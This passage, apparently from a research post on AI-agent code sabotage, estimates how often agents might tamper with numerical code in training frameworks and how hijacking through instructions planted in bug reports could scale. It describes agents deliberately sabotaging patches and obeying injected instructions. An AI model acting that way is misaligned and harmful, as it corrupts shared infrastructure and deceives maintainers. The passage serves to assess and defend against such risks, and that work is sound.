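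Low rates of sabotage also matter more when agents write a lot of code. If agents wrote 20,000 patches a year for a framework and sabotaged one in 10,000, they would produce two malicious patches a year. A test with 300 runs and no sabotage can rule out only rates above about 1%. The continuation results suggest having a person or a separate system check unfinished numerical work before another agent takes it over.

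An agent also doesn't need to be patient if someone else gives it the goal. An outsider could plant instructions in a bug report and try the same attack on many agents with little effort, without spending two years building a reputation. Hijacked agents therefore seem a more immediate concern than agents that decide on sabotage themselves.

### No known case

There appears to be no public case of deliberate numerical tampering in PyTorch, Megatron-LM or any other major training framework. This is some evidence that such attacks are uncommon, but only weak evidence that none have happened. One fast16 file sat in a public malware database for nearly a decade, and almost no antivirus programs flagged it. Maintainers of a training framework might also find and fix a malicious change but record it as an ordinary bug.

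Suppose each attempt had a 20% chance of becoming publicly known as deliberate. The chance of hearing about none of them would be 33% with five attempts (0.8⁵) and about 1% with 20. Hearing of no cases is therefore much stronger evidence against a large number of attempts than against a few.

The lack of reported attacks would be more informative if maintainers traced each serious numerical bug to the patch that introduced it and looked at the author's other changes. Most authors would have made an honest mistake, so this should be a routine part of fixing the bug and not an accusation.
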